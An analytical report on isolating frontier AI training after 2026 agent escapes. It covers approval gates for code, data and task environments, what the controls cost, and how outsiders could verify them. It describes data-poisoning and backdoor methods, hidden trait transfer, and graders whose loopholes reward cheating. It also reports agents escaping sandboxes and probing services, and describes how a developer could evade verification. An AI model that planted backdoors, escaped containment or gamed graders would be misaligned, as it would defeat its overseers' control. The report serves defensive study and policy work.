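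Giving people an AI's opinion also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. That favours requiring approval from a named individual rather than a team. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library ended up worse than those who didn't at understanding, reading and debugging code, which are the skills a reviewer needs. So a company that hands most of its programming to agents may gradually lose the people who could check the agents' work.

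### Fewer gated changes, AI reviewers or smaller trusted code

The simplest way to reduce the load is to gate fewer changes. If only 5% of the 5,000 changes needed human approval, the reading would fall to about 83 hours a day. Codex already works roughly like this, since most of its actions never leave the sandbox and need no approval. But somebody could sort a harmful change into the ungated tier. Agents may also learn which kinds of change go through unread, especially if training rewards them for finishing quickly. Randomly checking ungated changes would help the developer find those that should have been gated, but usually only after they had taken effect.

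Another option is to have AI read every change and a person sign off. This scales well, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models make better reviewers. But if the same model wrote the code, the AI reviewer may share its blind spots, and a person who sees "no problems found" beside an approve button will usually press it. A developer could use a different company's model as the reviewer. The developer could also hide the AI's verdict on some changes until the person has recorded their own, or plant faults to see who notices them.

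Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would pick a finished piece of work, which might consist of hundreds of edits, and question the team responsible without letting it use AI. Someone on the team would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but nobody would have to explain why the model acts as it does. If the team failed, work on that piece would stop until the team fixed the problem. Auditing only a sample of work could keep the cost modest. The audits are a sensible check on whether people understand what they approve, but they come too late to stop a bad firewall setting from taking effect, and no developer is known to have tried them.

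They also argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, which goes a little too far. An approver who can't follow a new training algorithm may still see that the change includes an unnecessary request for internet access. For containment, asking approvers a narrow question they can answer is often more useful than expecting them to understand the whole change.

The remaining option is to shrink the trusted code, meaning the code and settings that must be right for the isolation to hold. The sandbox launcher, network rules, signature check and monitors might account for 1% of changes, or 50 a day. Two people could each spend an hour on every one of these, for a total of 100 hours a day, compared with the 1,670 hours needed to skim everything. Each reviewer would have three times as long per change as when skimming. Removing a service also removes the need to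 review it carefully. OpenAI has moved in this direction since July, according to Campus Technology, by removing potentially vulnerable shared services and cutting the privileges that accounts hold permanently.

Shrinking the trusted code looks like the best place to start, because it makes the other two options safer. Developers can leave more changes ungated, or leave them to an AI reviewer, once those changes can no longer open a way out through the network boundary. Shrinking the trusted code takes a lot of engineering, and researchers lose some of the convenience of shared services and broad access. It also protects the boundary better than the model, because the training code, the training examples and the graders that reward the model are large and change constantly, and an error in any of them can do harm without touching the network.

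## Human approval of training data and task environments

A reviewer can read a 40-line code change in a few minutes, but nobody has time to read all the text a frontier model learns from. Reviewers of training data therefore have to approve something other than the full text, and what they can approve instead depends on the kind of input.

### Four kinds of input

Most of a model's training data is web text, which it learns from during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by practising predicting the next piece of text. Programs called crawlers save the web pages, and other software extracts and filters the text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open training set, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 0.067% come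 from Wikipedia. An approver who accepted only well-edited sites would have very little data, so approving the source mostly means approving a whole crawl and a list of sites to exclude.

Developers also license or buy data, such as news archives or contractor-written answers. These datasets have a named supplier, and some are small enough to read. One person working full time would need about five months to read Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, at one minute per example.

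A model may also learn from text that another model wrote. In that case, the approver can check which model wrote the text and what the developer asked it to write. Task environments are programs, so the approver can run them and try to break them.

| Input | Source | Processing code | A sample | Every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Only in bulk | Yes | Yes, but it misses rare documents | No |
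| Licensed or purchased sets | Yes, supplier by supplier | Yes, though the supplier may not show its own | Yes | Only for small sets |
| Model-generated data | Yes, including the model that wrote it | Yes | Yes, but harm may not be visible | Rarely, and reading may not help |
| Task environments | Yes | Yes, including the grader | Yes | Yes for hand-built ones, no for large generated sets |

### How long reading would take

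Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, or 11.25 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 375,000 working years of 2,000 hours each to read it all. Reading one word in a thousand would still take 375 working years.

A random sample works well for common problems. If 1% of documents have a fault, a sample of 300 contains at least one of them about 95% of the time. Deliberate tampering can be far rarer than that. If *k* of *N* documents are harmful and a reviewer draws *n* at random, the chance *P* that the sample contains at least one is

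P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−kn/N)

If 250 of one billion documents are harmful, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 2.5% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance, the sample has to be about three times the total number of documents divided by the number of harmful ones, which is 12 million. At three minutes per document, one reviewer would need two and a half working years to read the smaller sample and 300 years to read the larger one. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful document they read. If they notice only one in ten, the sample has to be ten times larger.

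Review takes much less reading when the reviewer knows where to look. If all 250 of the attacker's documents came from one new source with a million documents, a sample of 12,000 from that source would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and reading the sample would take about 600 hours. This is a good reason to record where data came from, although an attacker could remove this advantage by spreading the documents over many sources.

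### Why 250 documents might be enough

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They chose a fairly harmless backdoor, in which the model was meant to write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

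Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to plant a backdoor. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of the 24 setups three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

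Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, sampling becomes less useful as training sets grow, because *N* increases while *k* stays the same. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

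Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern in this experiment holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Llama 3 has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that makes a model safe and useful, and further clean training slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training set, rather than writing 250 of them.

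Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled two of these gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. When planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the backdoor survived all the later training. For 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger, the largest model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts. With another kind of trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

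But 0.1% of the data is far more than 250 documents. With 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the largest model misbehaved on only 1.4% of prompts, though this was a single training run. Training a model to take a harmful action seems to require much more poisoned data than training it to produce gibberish, which is somewhat reassuring.

The effect of model size is less clear. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models were easier to poison. Graf and colleagues saw nearly the opposite with a milder poison, meant to make a model favour one company over a rival. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models about ten times larger or more kept under 15%. Neither group tested models close to the size of a frontier model.

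### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A reviewer may notice something odd in a poisoned document. But the data that produces subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, may contain nothing odd. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student picks cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

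The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same base model, so when the student learns to imitate the teacher's output on any subject, its weights move slightly towards the teacher's and it acquires the preference too. This is consistent with the effect mostly disappearing between unrelated models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher showed no stronger preference for cats, dogs or tigers than before.

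Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on details of the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when it saw the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The rate before any fine-tuning was 9%.

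More worrying traits can pass through too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game and had it write number sequences. Students trained only on these numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another student partly picked up a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The researchers also found that transfer depended heavily on the setup. They trained all of these students with LoRA, so their results don't answer the objection from Nief and colleagues.

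The effect may therefore be weak or absent when a frontier developer trains all of a model's weights. But using different models for teacher and student isn't a reliable protection. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden preference to models from several other families, and none of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped it. Their success depended on the share of bad examples, whereas in the poisoning study it depended on the number, so a developer could cap the share of a fine-tuning set that comes from any one model.

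A student model can still learn an unwanted subject from its teacher model after that subject has been filtered out. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, removed the name of a commercial organisation from what the student was trained to produce, but the student's probability of giving that name still rose to 0.40 on average. For the kinds of transfer that occur naturally in language models, Madl found no check before training that reliably predicts the result. Some conditional behaviours, such as flattering the user by agreeing with a false claim, also escaped every check on the finished model. Madl concludes that for those behaviours, developers have to rely on controlling the teacher and the training process.

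*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising way to look for a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. Egan and colleagues fine-tune copies of one base model on data for different tasks, all written by the same teacher model, and compare how the weights change. The skills needed vary from task to task, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes differ between tasks, S⁻¹Δ̄ points roughly towards the trait. Moving the weights further in that direction makes the model start talking about, for example, its favourite animal. However, the method produces a direction whether or not there is a trait, and Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences.

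When a model generates training data, it makes more sense to approve the model than the data. A model that has failed a safety review, or hasn't had one, shouldn't generate training data for its successor, even if the data looks clean.

### A gate for data

Suppose a supplier offers a developer two million answers to programming questions. The approver needs a signed provenance record, which shows where each file came from and what anyone has done to it since. It should state who wrote the answers, whether a model helped and which one, and what the supplier removed. The signature doesn't prove these claims are true, so the developer must still decide whether to trust the supplier. If the supplier later turns out to have been careless or malicious, the developer can use the record to find every model trained on the supplier's files. Graf and colleagues point out that repairing a poisoned model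 may require retraining it from scratch.

Each file also gets a fingerprint, a short value that software computes from its contents and that changes if the file does. The training cluster loads only files whose fingerprints match the approved ones, much as with signed programs. This is especially useful for web data, because some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could buy some of those addresses and put new content there. A fingerprint taken when the list was made would reveal the switch, but not whether the original page was harmless.

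Human review is most useful for the data-processing code, because the code is short compared with the data and one line can switch off a filter or feed the model the same source a hundred times. The approval gate for code can cover it without special arrangements.

Automated filters are the only part of the process that checks every document. Graf and colleagues simulated outsiders adding text to other people's web pages, then ran the pages through the kind of filters used for open training sets. Only 5.5% of these pages passed, but the rate for pages with ordinary comments was only slightly higher, at 7.2%, so the filters were mostly removing poor-quality pages rather than detecting the planted text. The group estimated that planted text could get into a training set through about 0.13% of crawled pages, which is nearly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

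How much a filter needs to catch depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker can plant. If an attacker plants 250 and the filter catches 60%, 100 remain, which was too few in the original study. If an attacker plants 25,000, 250 will get past a filter that catches 99%. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch almost everything because a small amount of poison is enough, but a mediocre filter is still worth having, particularly when the developer also makes it difficult for outsiders to add large amounts of text.

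People can then read a targeted sample. For the two million answers, they might pick those on which two filters disagreed, unrelated answers that share an odd phrase, and any that describe how an AI model should behave. It also helps to read a small random sample, because an attacker who knows the selection rules could write answers that avoid them.

Until all this is finished, the new files should stay in quarantine, such as the staging area in the draft SL5 standard, where no training run can use them. Meanwhile, the developer can train a small trial model with the new data and compare it with one trained without it. This may reveal obvious damage, but it probably won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. For example, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

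The approver signs off on the source, the code and the check results, but can't vouch for each of the two million answers. An outsider also can't use these records to verify which data the developer used. Because clean data can't be guaranteed, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what the finished agent does, for instance by asking a person to confirm risky commands. Isolation also helps. The backdoor in their experiment had to download a program from the internet, so it would have failed in an offline training run, but it could still have worked on a customer's computer.

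### Reviewing a task environment

A reviewer can examine a task environment much more thoroughly than a web crawl. The reviewer should first check that the model can solve the task with the tools it has, unlike the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved before the July test. Whoever builds the environment should supply a worked solution, and the reviewer should run it in the same sandbox the model will use. If a developer includes impossible tasks to teach the model to admit that it can't solve them, the grader has to reward that admission.

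The grader needs at least as much attention. In the chess game that Dubiński and colleagues used, the model faces a chess engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The game is a useful test of whether a model cheats, but a developer that used it for RL and rewarded wins would be training the model to tamper. A reviewer can look for such loopholes by submitting an empty answer, editing files that the grader reads, and copying the expected output without doing the work. An agent can help. A few failed attempts to cheat are weak evidence that a grader is sound, because a model in RL may try the same task thousands of times, and training will reinforce the use of any loophole it finds.

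The reviewer also has to find out which services the environment can reach, directly or through another service, and test the connections from inside the environment. These include shared storage, where agents can leave each other messages. The reviewer has to check the details of the fictional scenario too. In Anthropic's test, a quick search could have shown that the fictional company shared its name with a real website. If the developer wants the results kept private, the instructions shouldn't tell the model to publish anything.

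The person on call should be able to halt the run from outside the sandbox. The reviewer should see this halt work before training begins, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed when it was needed in September. The agent should also be able to report that a task looks impossible and end the attempt without penalty, so that it has less reason to look for a workaround.

Approval should cover a fixed package that includes the task, files, tools and grader, with a single fingerprint for the whole package. An environment that downloads a component each time it starts can change after approval without anyone editing it.

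### Environments by the hundred thousand

If a review like this takes two hours, one person can check 200 hand-built environments in about ten weeks. But developers can also have a model write environments. Checking 100,000 of them would take one person 100 working years, and the developer would have replaced them many times before the review was finished.

Sampling is more useful for task environments than for web text, because environments from the same generator tend to have the same faults. If 1% of them have a broken grader, a sample of 300, which takes 600 hours to review, will probably include at least one. The developer can then fix the generator and correct the other environments. But if someone had tampered with only one environment, the sample would have just a 0.3% chance of including it.

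Software can do some of the checks without a person, such as rejecting any environment that doesn't come with a solution its grader accepts and a set of known cheats its grader rejects. But the same model may have written the task, the solution and the grader, and a misunderstanding in one is likely to be in all three. Having a different model write the solution without seeing the grader would catch some of these mistakes. Network access is easier to handle, because one approved launcher can control the connections of all 100,000 environments.

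The graders are numerous, varied and hard to test automatically, so the developer will probably miss some loopholes before training and have to look for them during the run. A sudden jump in a model's score on one group of tasks is a good sign that something is wrong, and people can read the highest-scoring attempts. By then training has already rewarded the cheating, so the developer may have to go back to a version of the model saved before the jump.

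## What the controls cost in research speed

Rebuilding networks, testing task environments and waiting for a second approver all take time away from research, but no frontier developer has published how much. OpenAI has come closest, writing on 18 August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either.

Some of these delays happen once, such as those from redesigning the network and moving existing work onto it. Others, such as those from monitoring, missing tools and waiting for approval, continue for as long as the control is in force. A one-time delay of five weeks matters little over several years, but a permanent 10% slowdown delays research by about five weeks every year.

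### The pauses of 2026

The most visible delays so far were pauses in training and testing:

| Developer | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet | From July. A restricted way to run code returned fairly quickly, and other work resumed case by case |
| OpenAI | RL on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
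| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Its higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported the September pause while it was under way, and Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* gives the pause's length. Anthropic also reassigned 150 engineers, which would amount to 25 engineer-years if they spent two months on the work. Earlier in August, Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

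OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. Some projects lost more than that, since a significant number of workloads were still waiting in mid-August to move to the new environments. OpenAI's research overall probably lost less, because smaller training runs continued. The Rundown AI, summarising OpenAI's own figures, reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This doesn't show that the pauses had no effect on research speed, because OpenAI also had more computing power than before, the count treats small trials and large runs alike, and people whose work had stopped may not have counted as active.

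### Costs of the incidents and costs of isolation

Part of this lost time came from failures of containment, not from containment itself. After an escape, a developer has to stop work, investigate and sometimes discard a model. Campus Technology reports that OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved in the July attack and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI also abandoned training of the model that escaped in September. If the isolation had held, OpenAI could have kept working on both.

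The August pause is harder to classify. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks and announces new* (2026), OpenAI calls the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also decided that Astra, a model in development, might have critical hacking abilities, and it had committed under its own rules to pause development in that case. So it might have paused in August even if nothing had escaped in July.

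Isolation does require extra work, mainly in engineering. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), members of OpenAI's technical staff said in early August that the company was slowing testing while it upgraded its security. But OpenAI was rebuilding in a hurry, with much of the affected work already stopped. A developer that built the new environments first could move workloads across one at a time while the rest kept running. Planned isolation would therefore probably slow research less than OpenAI's pauses suggest.

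They also roughly estimate that if better isolation would have prevented only the September pause, OpenAI could have accepted a 3% slowdown for a year and lost no time overall. If it would have prevented the August pause too, the estimate rises to 7%. This counts only OpenAI's time, not the harm to Hugging Face and others.

### Costs that recur

Monitoring is the only recurring overhead with a published figure. OpenAI estimated in August that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, and says the figure varies substantially between workloads. An RL run involves both inference, which means running the model to produce output, and adjusting the model's weights. If 60% of a run's compute goes into the model's attempts at tasks and OpenAI monitors all of them, the run needs 12% more compute, so a 60-day run would take about 67 days on the same hardware. The Next Web reports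 that OpenAI will not bill customers for monitoring, so the company has to buy more computing power or do less with what it has.

An air gap wouldn't remove this overhead, and it might make the monitors harder to run, because they would have to share the accelerators inside the gap with the training run.

OpenAI now also requires a red-teaming campaign of simulated attacks before every frontier training run, according to Clubic. The September campaign fitted within the 11-day pause. A similar campaign before each run could add a week or more, unless it takes place while engineers are still preparing the run.

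The delay from missing tools is harder to estimate. Without a package service like the one OpenAI used, somebody has to predict which packages each task requires and install them beforehand, and a wrong prediction wastes the attempt.

A physical air gap requires more staff on site and duplicate services that somebody has to maintain. One of the cheaper requirements is the draft SL5 standard's rule that at least two people must always be present. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, and covering two takes about ten. A company with thousands of researchers can easily afford that, but moving the researchers would cost far more.

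### How an approval wait slows an experiment

Let *T* be the time one experiment takes, from the idea to the result, and *g* the time a researcher waits for approval before it can start. Then

relative speed = T / (T + g)

A four-hour wait turns a 24-hour cycle into a 28-hour one, so research proceeds at 86% of its former speed, a slowdown of 14%. The same wait turns a two-hour cycle into a six-hour one, which is three times as long. The table gives the relative speed for several combinations:

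| Experiment cycle | One-hour wait | Four-hour wait | 24-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| 24 hours | 96% | 86% | 50% |
| 1 week | 99% | 98% | 88% |
| 30 days | Over 99% | 99% | 97% |

Waiting for approval adds little to the length of a month-long training run, but it can severely slow the quick trials in which researchers find bugs and discard bad ideas. The wait is longer when approvers work only office hours, since a request submitted at six on Friday evening sits for 63 hours until they return at nine on Monday morning.

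The same approval wait slows research more as AI agents speed up the rest of the work. If agents cut a 24-hour cycle to six hours, a four-hour wait slows research by 40% instead of 14%. A project that needs a four-hour approval before every step can't take more than six steps a day, however fast the agents become.

These figures assume that every experiment needs its own approval. If a reviewer instead approves a sandbox design once and researchers run 50 two-hour experiments inside it, the four-hour wait adds just under five minutes to each experiment, and research runs at 96% of its original speed. The number of separate approvals therefore matters at least as much as how long each one takes.

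The formula also counts a researcher's waiting time as idle time. Most researchers would work on something else while they waited, so their total output would fall by less than the speed of any single project. They would still lose some time picking up the first project again, and results that other people depend on would arrive late.

### Why a busy gate becomes slow

The wait isn't fixed, because it depends on how busy the reviewers are. Queueing theory gives a simple estimate. If reviewers can finish μ requests an hour and λ requests arrive each hour, the average time from submission to decision is

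1 / (μ − λ) hours

If a review team can finish ten requests an hour and eight arrive each hour, approval takes half an hour on average. If requests rise by less than a fifth, to 9.5 an hour, the average time quadruples to two hours. At 9.9 requests an hour, it reaches ten hours. For researchers who need approval for every two-hour experiment, the move from eight requests an hour to 9.5 would cut their speed from 80% to 50% of what it would be without approvals.

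Delays grow this quickly because requests arrive unevenly. A team that is free a fifth of the time can clear a burst of requests, but a team that is almost always busy carries the backlog into the next burst. Adding capacity shortens delays just as quickly. If the developer raised the team's capacity from 10 requests an hour to 12, each request would take an average of 24 minutes when 9.5 arrive an hour.

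Fast approval requires reviewers who are idle some of the time, but an idle cluster wastes much more money than idle reviewers do. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per accelerator, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators costs $32,000 an hour. Leaving the whole cluster idle during a four-hour wait for approval would cost $128,000, enough to pay several reviewers to work nights for a week.

The formula is only a guide because it treats the team as a single reviewer and assumes requests arrive at random. It also leaves out how people react to a long queue. Researchers may bundle several changes into one request, which takes longer to read. Reviewers may clear the backlog by reading less, as they did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. The measured wait then stays short, but reviewers catch fewer problems.

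### Approval in ordinary software companies

The best-known evidence on how approval affects software teams comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google. The book *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on about 23,000 survey responses that DORA collected over four years. Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, released software less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from failures. But their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. The book concludes that this kind of approval is worse than having no approval process.

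DORA's 2019 report similarly found that organisations with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It again found no evidence that formal outside review reduced the rate of failed changes.

This is evidence only against approval by an outside body. Teams whose members reviewed one another's changes did better than teams that needed outside approval, and requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no clear relationship with performance. DORA recommends review by colleagues, backed by automated tests, which is close to the gate described earlier for shared training code, where one independent engineer reads the change. The proposed rule for containment changes, with a security specialist as second approver, is closer to the outside approval associated with worse performance, although a specialist who tests the connections from inside a sandbox does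 more than a board that reads summaries once a week.

DORA's results come from surveys, so they show that slow teams and heavy approval go together, not that one causes the other. Banks and government agencies may have both because their software is old and their regulators are strict. The failures DORA counted were ones that somebody noticed and had to repair, such as an outage after a release. Moving fast and fixing mistakes afterwards makes sense for a web company, which can usually reverse a bad release within minutes. A frontier developer can't reverse a theft of its weights or an attack on another company, so for changes that could lead to either, reducing the risk may justify a delay that an ordinary software company would reject.

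### Engineering without the internet

Evidence about programming behind an air gap is mostly anecdotal. One programmer, who served in the Israeli military and spent about six years developing software on a disconnected network, calls the work annoying but doable. The programmer expects engineers to give up more by working this way because of AI tools. An engineer at an AI company could still use the company's own models on the disconnected network, but each outside product, such as the coding tool Cursor, would need a separate agreement and installation, and a company might want ten such products.

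Another programmer who had worked offline found documentation the main obstacle. Many software projects don't offer their manuals for download, and the manuals that can be downloaded often lack a good search function. A few programs don't work at all without a connection. A language model stored on the same computer helped, because it could answer questions too vague for a search of saved pages. Both programmers thought a company with enough money could make an air-gapped network fairly comfortable, for instance by copying a large programming forum and building a search index for thousands of manuals.

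These accounts come from two people, neither of whom ran a frontier training cluster. A frontier developer would have a much better model inside the air gap than they did, which should make up for some of the missing tools. But its job would also be much harder, because it would have thousands of staff and far more software to keep up to date.

The first programmer also recommends starting early. A company that begins before the threat is urgent can let staff keep working from home while it sets up secure offices nearer to them. If it waits for a crisis, its security team will be too busy to do anything except ban working from home. OpenAI stopped work first and rebuilt afterwards, which fits this advice.

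### Whether the cost is worth paying alone

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to air-gapping on practical grounds in comments to Fortune. According to Clubic, he said research teams would practically have to be based inside the data centres, "in Iowa or anywhere else in the world". Developers build data centres where power and land are available, often far from where their researchers want to live, so some researchers would probably leave for a competitor.

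His objection applies to a strict air gap but hardly at all to offline training. Clubic reports that OpenAI's researchers still control their experiments remotely, while the models can access only saved pages. The links OpenAI kept for metrics, logging and authentication help make this possible, although Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. The disconnected San Francisco office in the draft SL5 standard is a compromise, since researchers could stay in the city but would have to come in to work.

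The anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted earlier disputes that isolation is easy. Infocom reports that nearly all of the engineer's posts drew five to ten comments telling OpenAI simply to unplug its models. The engineer took this to mean that the public doesn't understand how labs train and test models. About a month later, OpenAI announced that it had largely done what the commenters wanted for its models, if not for the cluster. According to Engadget, the company now says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet. The engineer was probably right about the amount of work involved, but it turned out to be possible within months. Infocom considers it uncertain whether saved pages will train models as well as the open internet would. If they don't, the controls will lead to weaker models rather than longer schedules.

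Limiting approval to risky work answers part of the engineer's concern. Researchers could keep changing their experiments inside an approved sandbox and wait only when they wanted a new connection or permission. OpenAI already has a similar rule for its own computers, a "deny-by-default" system under which outside connections need approval, according to Futurism, which cites a Financial Times report. OpenAI has continued to release leading models, so the rule can't have slowed its research severely, but nobody has published how long its staff wait. The rule also did not keep agents away from the package service in July.

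Adler also doubts that the security gain justifies the burden for a company that air-gaps its cluster when its rivals don't. His objection is strong for theft, because a government that can't steal one company's model may steal a similar one from a rival, so the first company bears the full burden and the world gains little. The objection is weaker for escapes, because a company that contains its own agents prevents the attacks those agents would have carried out, whatever its rivals do. It also avoids pauses like OpenAI's.

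How much a developer loses by slowing down depends on its lead. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and its controls make it 14% slower while the rival continues at full speed, it loses 0.14 months of its lead each month, and the lead lasts about 21 months. With a 5% slowdown, the lead lasts five years. A developer with no lead falls behind immediately. The loss could be larger, because a developer that falls behind may earn less and so buy less computing power. If its models speed up its own research, it also loses some of that help.

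Developers seem to take this risk seriously. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if its models showed certain capabilities, but weakened this commitment in February. If every developer had to adopt the same controls, all of them would slow down, so most of the competitive disadvantage would disappear. Customers would still have to wait longer for better models.

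Some people would count a general slowdown as a benefit. If models improve faster than anyone can learn to control them, extra months give safety researchers and governments time to catch up. OpenAI presented its August pause partly in this way, calling it evidence that it was "pacing model development", according to Fortune. An approval gate would hardly affect a long training run, but it would slow a rapid series of experiments run by AI agents, which is the kind of research that most concerns people who worry about AI systems improving themselves.

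But the approval requirement would also slow safety research, which uses the same clusters and often needs quick experiments. In August, OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment work to its new environments first. A developer could similarly review safety experiments before others, although researchers would then have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety work.

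## How outsiders could verify the controls

Developers would accept the burden of isolation and approval more readily if they knew their rivals faced it too. Someone outside each company has to be able to check this, because companies' own figures aren't always enough. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Outside researchers later put the share even eligible for monitoring at only about 75 to 94% for its stronger models. The two figures may count different traffic, but without the outside research, nobody outside OpenAI would have known that they differed.

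A developer that says it trains in isolation and approves every change is claiming that the cluster has no unapproved link to the outside, that only approved software and data ran on it, and that the approvers used real judgement. The first claim is the easiest to check, because an inspector can find a cable. The second is harder, because the records that software and data leave may be false or incomplete. The third is the hardest, because a careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one.

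### Finding the links

An inspector needs a list of approved network links before looking for unapproved ones, and OpenAI's public statements don't provide one. In November OpenAI described perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet", but a month earlier Diario TI had reported that OpenAI's experiments still needed some outside connections. These accounts could both be true if the remaining links lead only to the company's other systems. A usable list would give each link's two ends, purpose, direction and top speed.

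To verify a physical air gap, the inspector follows every cable that leaves a rack to its other end and looks for wireless devices and management ports. The inspector doesn't need to see the model or its code. The result holds only for that day, so the inspector would put numbered seals on cabinets and unused ports and come back unannounced. It also covers only that building, so a developer could still train somewhere else, perhaps on rented machines in another country.

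Offline training leaves network links in place, so the inspector has to find out what they carry. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable to the inspector's own recorder. Even if the traffic is encrypted, the recorder captures its destination, timing and volume. The inspector could use these records to spot a new destination or a large theft of data, but could easily miss one short question to a chatbot, like the one in September.

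The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes bandwidth monitors that engineers could add to existing hardware. Each monitor would remotely report its measurements, along with evidence that nobody had tampered with it, but would reveal nothing about the computation itself.

Much of the thinking about measured limits comes from a different problem, which is how governments could slow AI training without shutting off the AI services people use. Chips in training constantly exchange huge updates, while chips that serve users exchange mostly text. A rack of about 100 accelerators needs to receive only around 20 kilobytes a second to serve users, judging by the amount of text Google processes and a rough count of its chips. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second per rack would therefore allow normal service but obstruct ordinary training.

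The cap would be less effective against RL, because RL consists mostly of the model attempting tasks, which needs about as little communication as serving users. A developer could run the attempts on inspected machines and adjust the weights in a hidden cluster containing perhaps 5% of its chips. To prevent this, verifiers might have to account for over 95% of the inspected machines' work, or wipe the machines' memory every few minutes. Both methods look achievable, but neither is established.

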